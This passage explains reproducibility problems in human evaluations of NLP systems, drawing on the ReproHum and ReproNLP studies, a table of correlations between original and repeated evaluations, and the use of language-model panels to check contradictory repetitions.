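The ReproHum project set out to learn what makes human evaluations in language processing repeatable, and began by looking for published evaluations that other teams could repeat. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) report in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* that only 13 per cent of papers met the project's conditions, which included sufficiently low barriers to repetition. Two of the main obstacles were that papers often left out essential information about the raters, materials or instructions, and that the researchers who could have supplied it did not always reply.

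A team may also struggle to find suitable raters. *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023) describes a repeat evaluation of a tool that detects added or missing content in translations. The original study covered translation from English into Chinese and German, but the new team could find enough skilled raters only for German.

Teams have nevertheless repeated a number of evaluations in yearly rounds, now called ReproNLP. *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) describes the fourth. In that round, Loakman and Lin (2024, *ReproHum #0087-01*) repeated an evaluation from a 2020 study of explanations for fact-checking verdicts. For each of 40 claims, raters ranked three explanations, one reference version and two from models, by how well they covered the important points. The results differed slightly from the originals but supported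 the same main conclusions.

A second team repeated the same evaluation, and its results contradicted those of the first repetition. Huidrom and Belz (2025) examined this case and two similar ones in *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*. The organisers had matched the experimental details closely, so the main intended difference was the panel of raters. The table shows how each repetition's average scores correlated with the original ones. A correlation of 1 means the scores rise and fall together perfectly, 0 means no linear relationship, and a negative value means they tend to move in opposite directions.

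| What raters judged | Entries compared | Repetition that agreed | Repetition that did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of fact-checking explanations | 3 | 1.00 | −0.54 |
| Informativeness of meeting summaries | 7 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Coherence of basketball reports | 5 | 0.93 | −0.57 |
| Lack of repetition in basketball reports | 5 | 0.87 | −0.62 |
| Grammar of basketball reports | 5 | 0.91 | −0.42 |

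In the original basketball study, reports from a simple template system came last on all three criteria. In one repetition they came last again, and in the other they came first. The perfect correlation for the fact-checking explanations is weaker evidence than it looks. Three entries have only six possible orders, so a repetition with random scores would reproduce the original order one time in six.

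Scores could change a lot even when a ranking held. In the original study of meeting summaries, six machine systems averaged between 2.92 and 3.52 out of 5. In the repetition that agreed with it, they averaged between 1.53 and 2.68, while human-written summaries scored 4.70 and 4.60. With a pass mark of 3, five of the six systems would have passed the first time and none the second. One system also fell from second place among the six to joint fourth.

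Researchers could not always reproduce the original calculations either. The individual ratings of the fact-checking explanations are still available, but the program that averaged them for each system is not. Both teams that repeated the evaluation rewrote the program and got different results from the same ratings. Huidrom and Belz's version gave slightly different results again.

These three cases show that two teams can follow nearly identical procedures and reach opposite conclusions. Huidrom and Belz chose the cases for their contradictions, so they do not show how often evaluations fail to repeat. The original panels had only three or four raters each, about as many as the clinic has. The clinic could run a small repeat of its own evaluation by asking three nurses at another hospital to judge the answers to 30 of its questions, with the same guidelines and without seeing the earlier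 scores.

### Using language models to break the tie

When two repetitions contradict each other, a third could help to decide between them, but it would cost as much as the others. Huidrom and Belz used language models instead. They gave the models instructions close to the human raters' and grouped them into panels of three or four to match the number of people. The results from all 12 panels supported the original study and the repetition that agreed with it. The panels' scores correlated with the original ones at between 0.84 and 0.99, except on grammar, where the correlations for the two panels were 0.70 and 0.83.

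Huidrom and Belz conclude that the outlying repetitions are probably less reliable. They suggest that one team may have lost the link between the meeting summaries and their scores, which would explain a correlation near zero. For the basketball reports, they suggest that a programming error may have reversed the signs of the scores. This cannot fully explain the difference, because undoing the reversal would change the correlation for coherence from −0.57 to 0.57, still far below the other repetition's 0.93. They also accept that an unusual panel of raters could have caused some of the differences.

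The models' verdict is weaker evidence than 12 independent votes would be, because the nine panels that judged meeting summaries were different combinations of six models. The models and the original raters may also have shared a bias, such as a preference for longer summaries.

*The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2025 round of ReproNLP was the first to include checks by language models. Such checks can give a team a reason to look for a mistake, but someone would still have to examine the ratings and code behind the outlying results to find out whether there was one.
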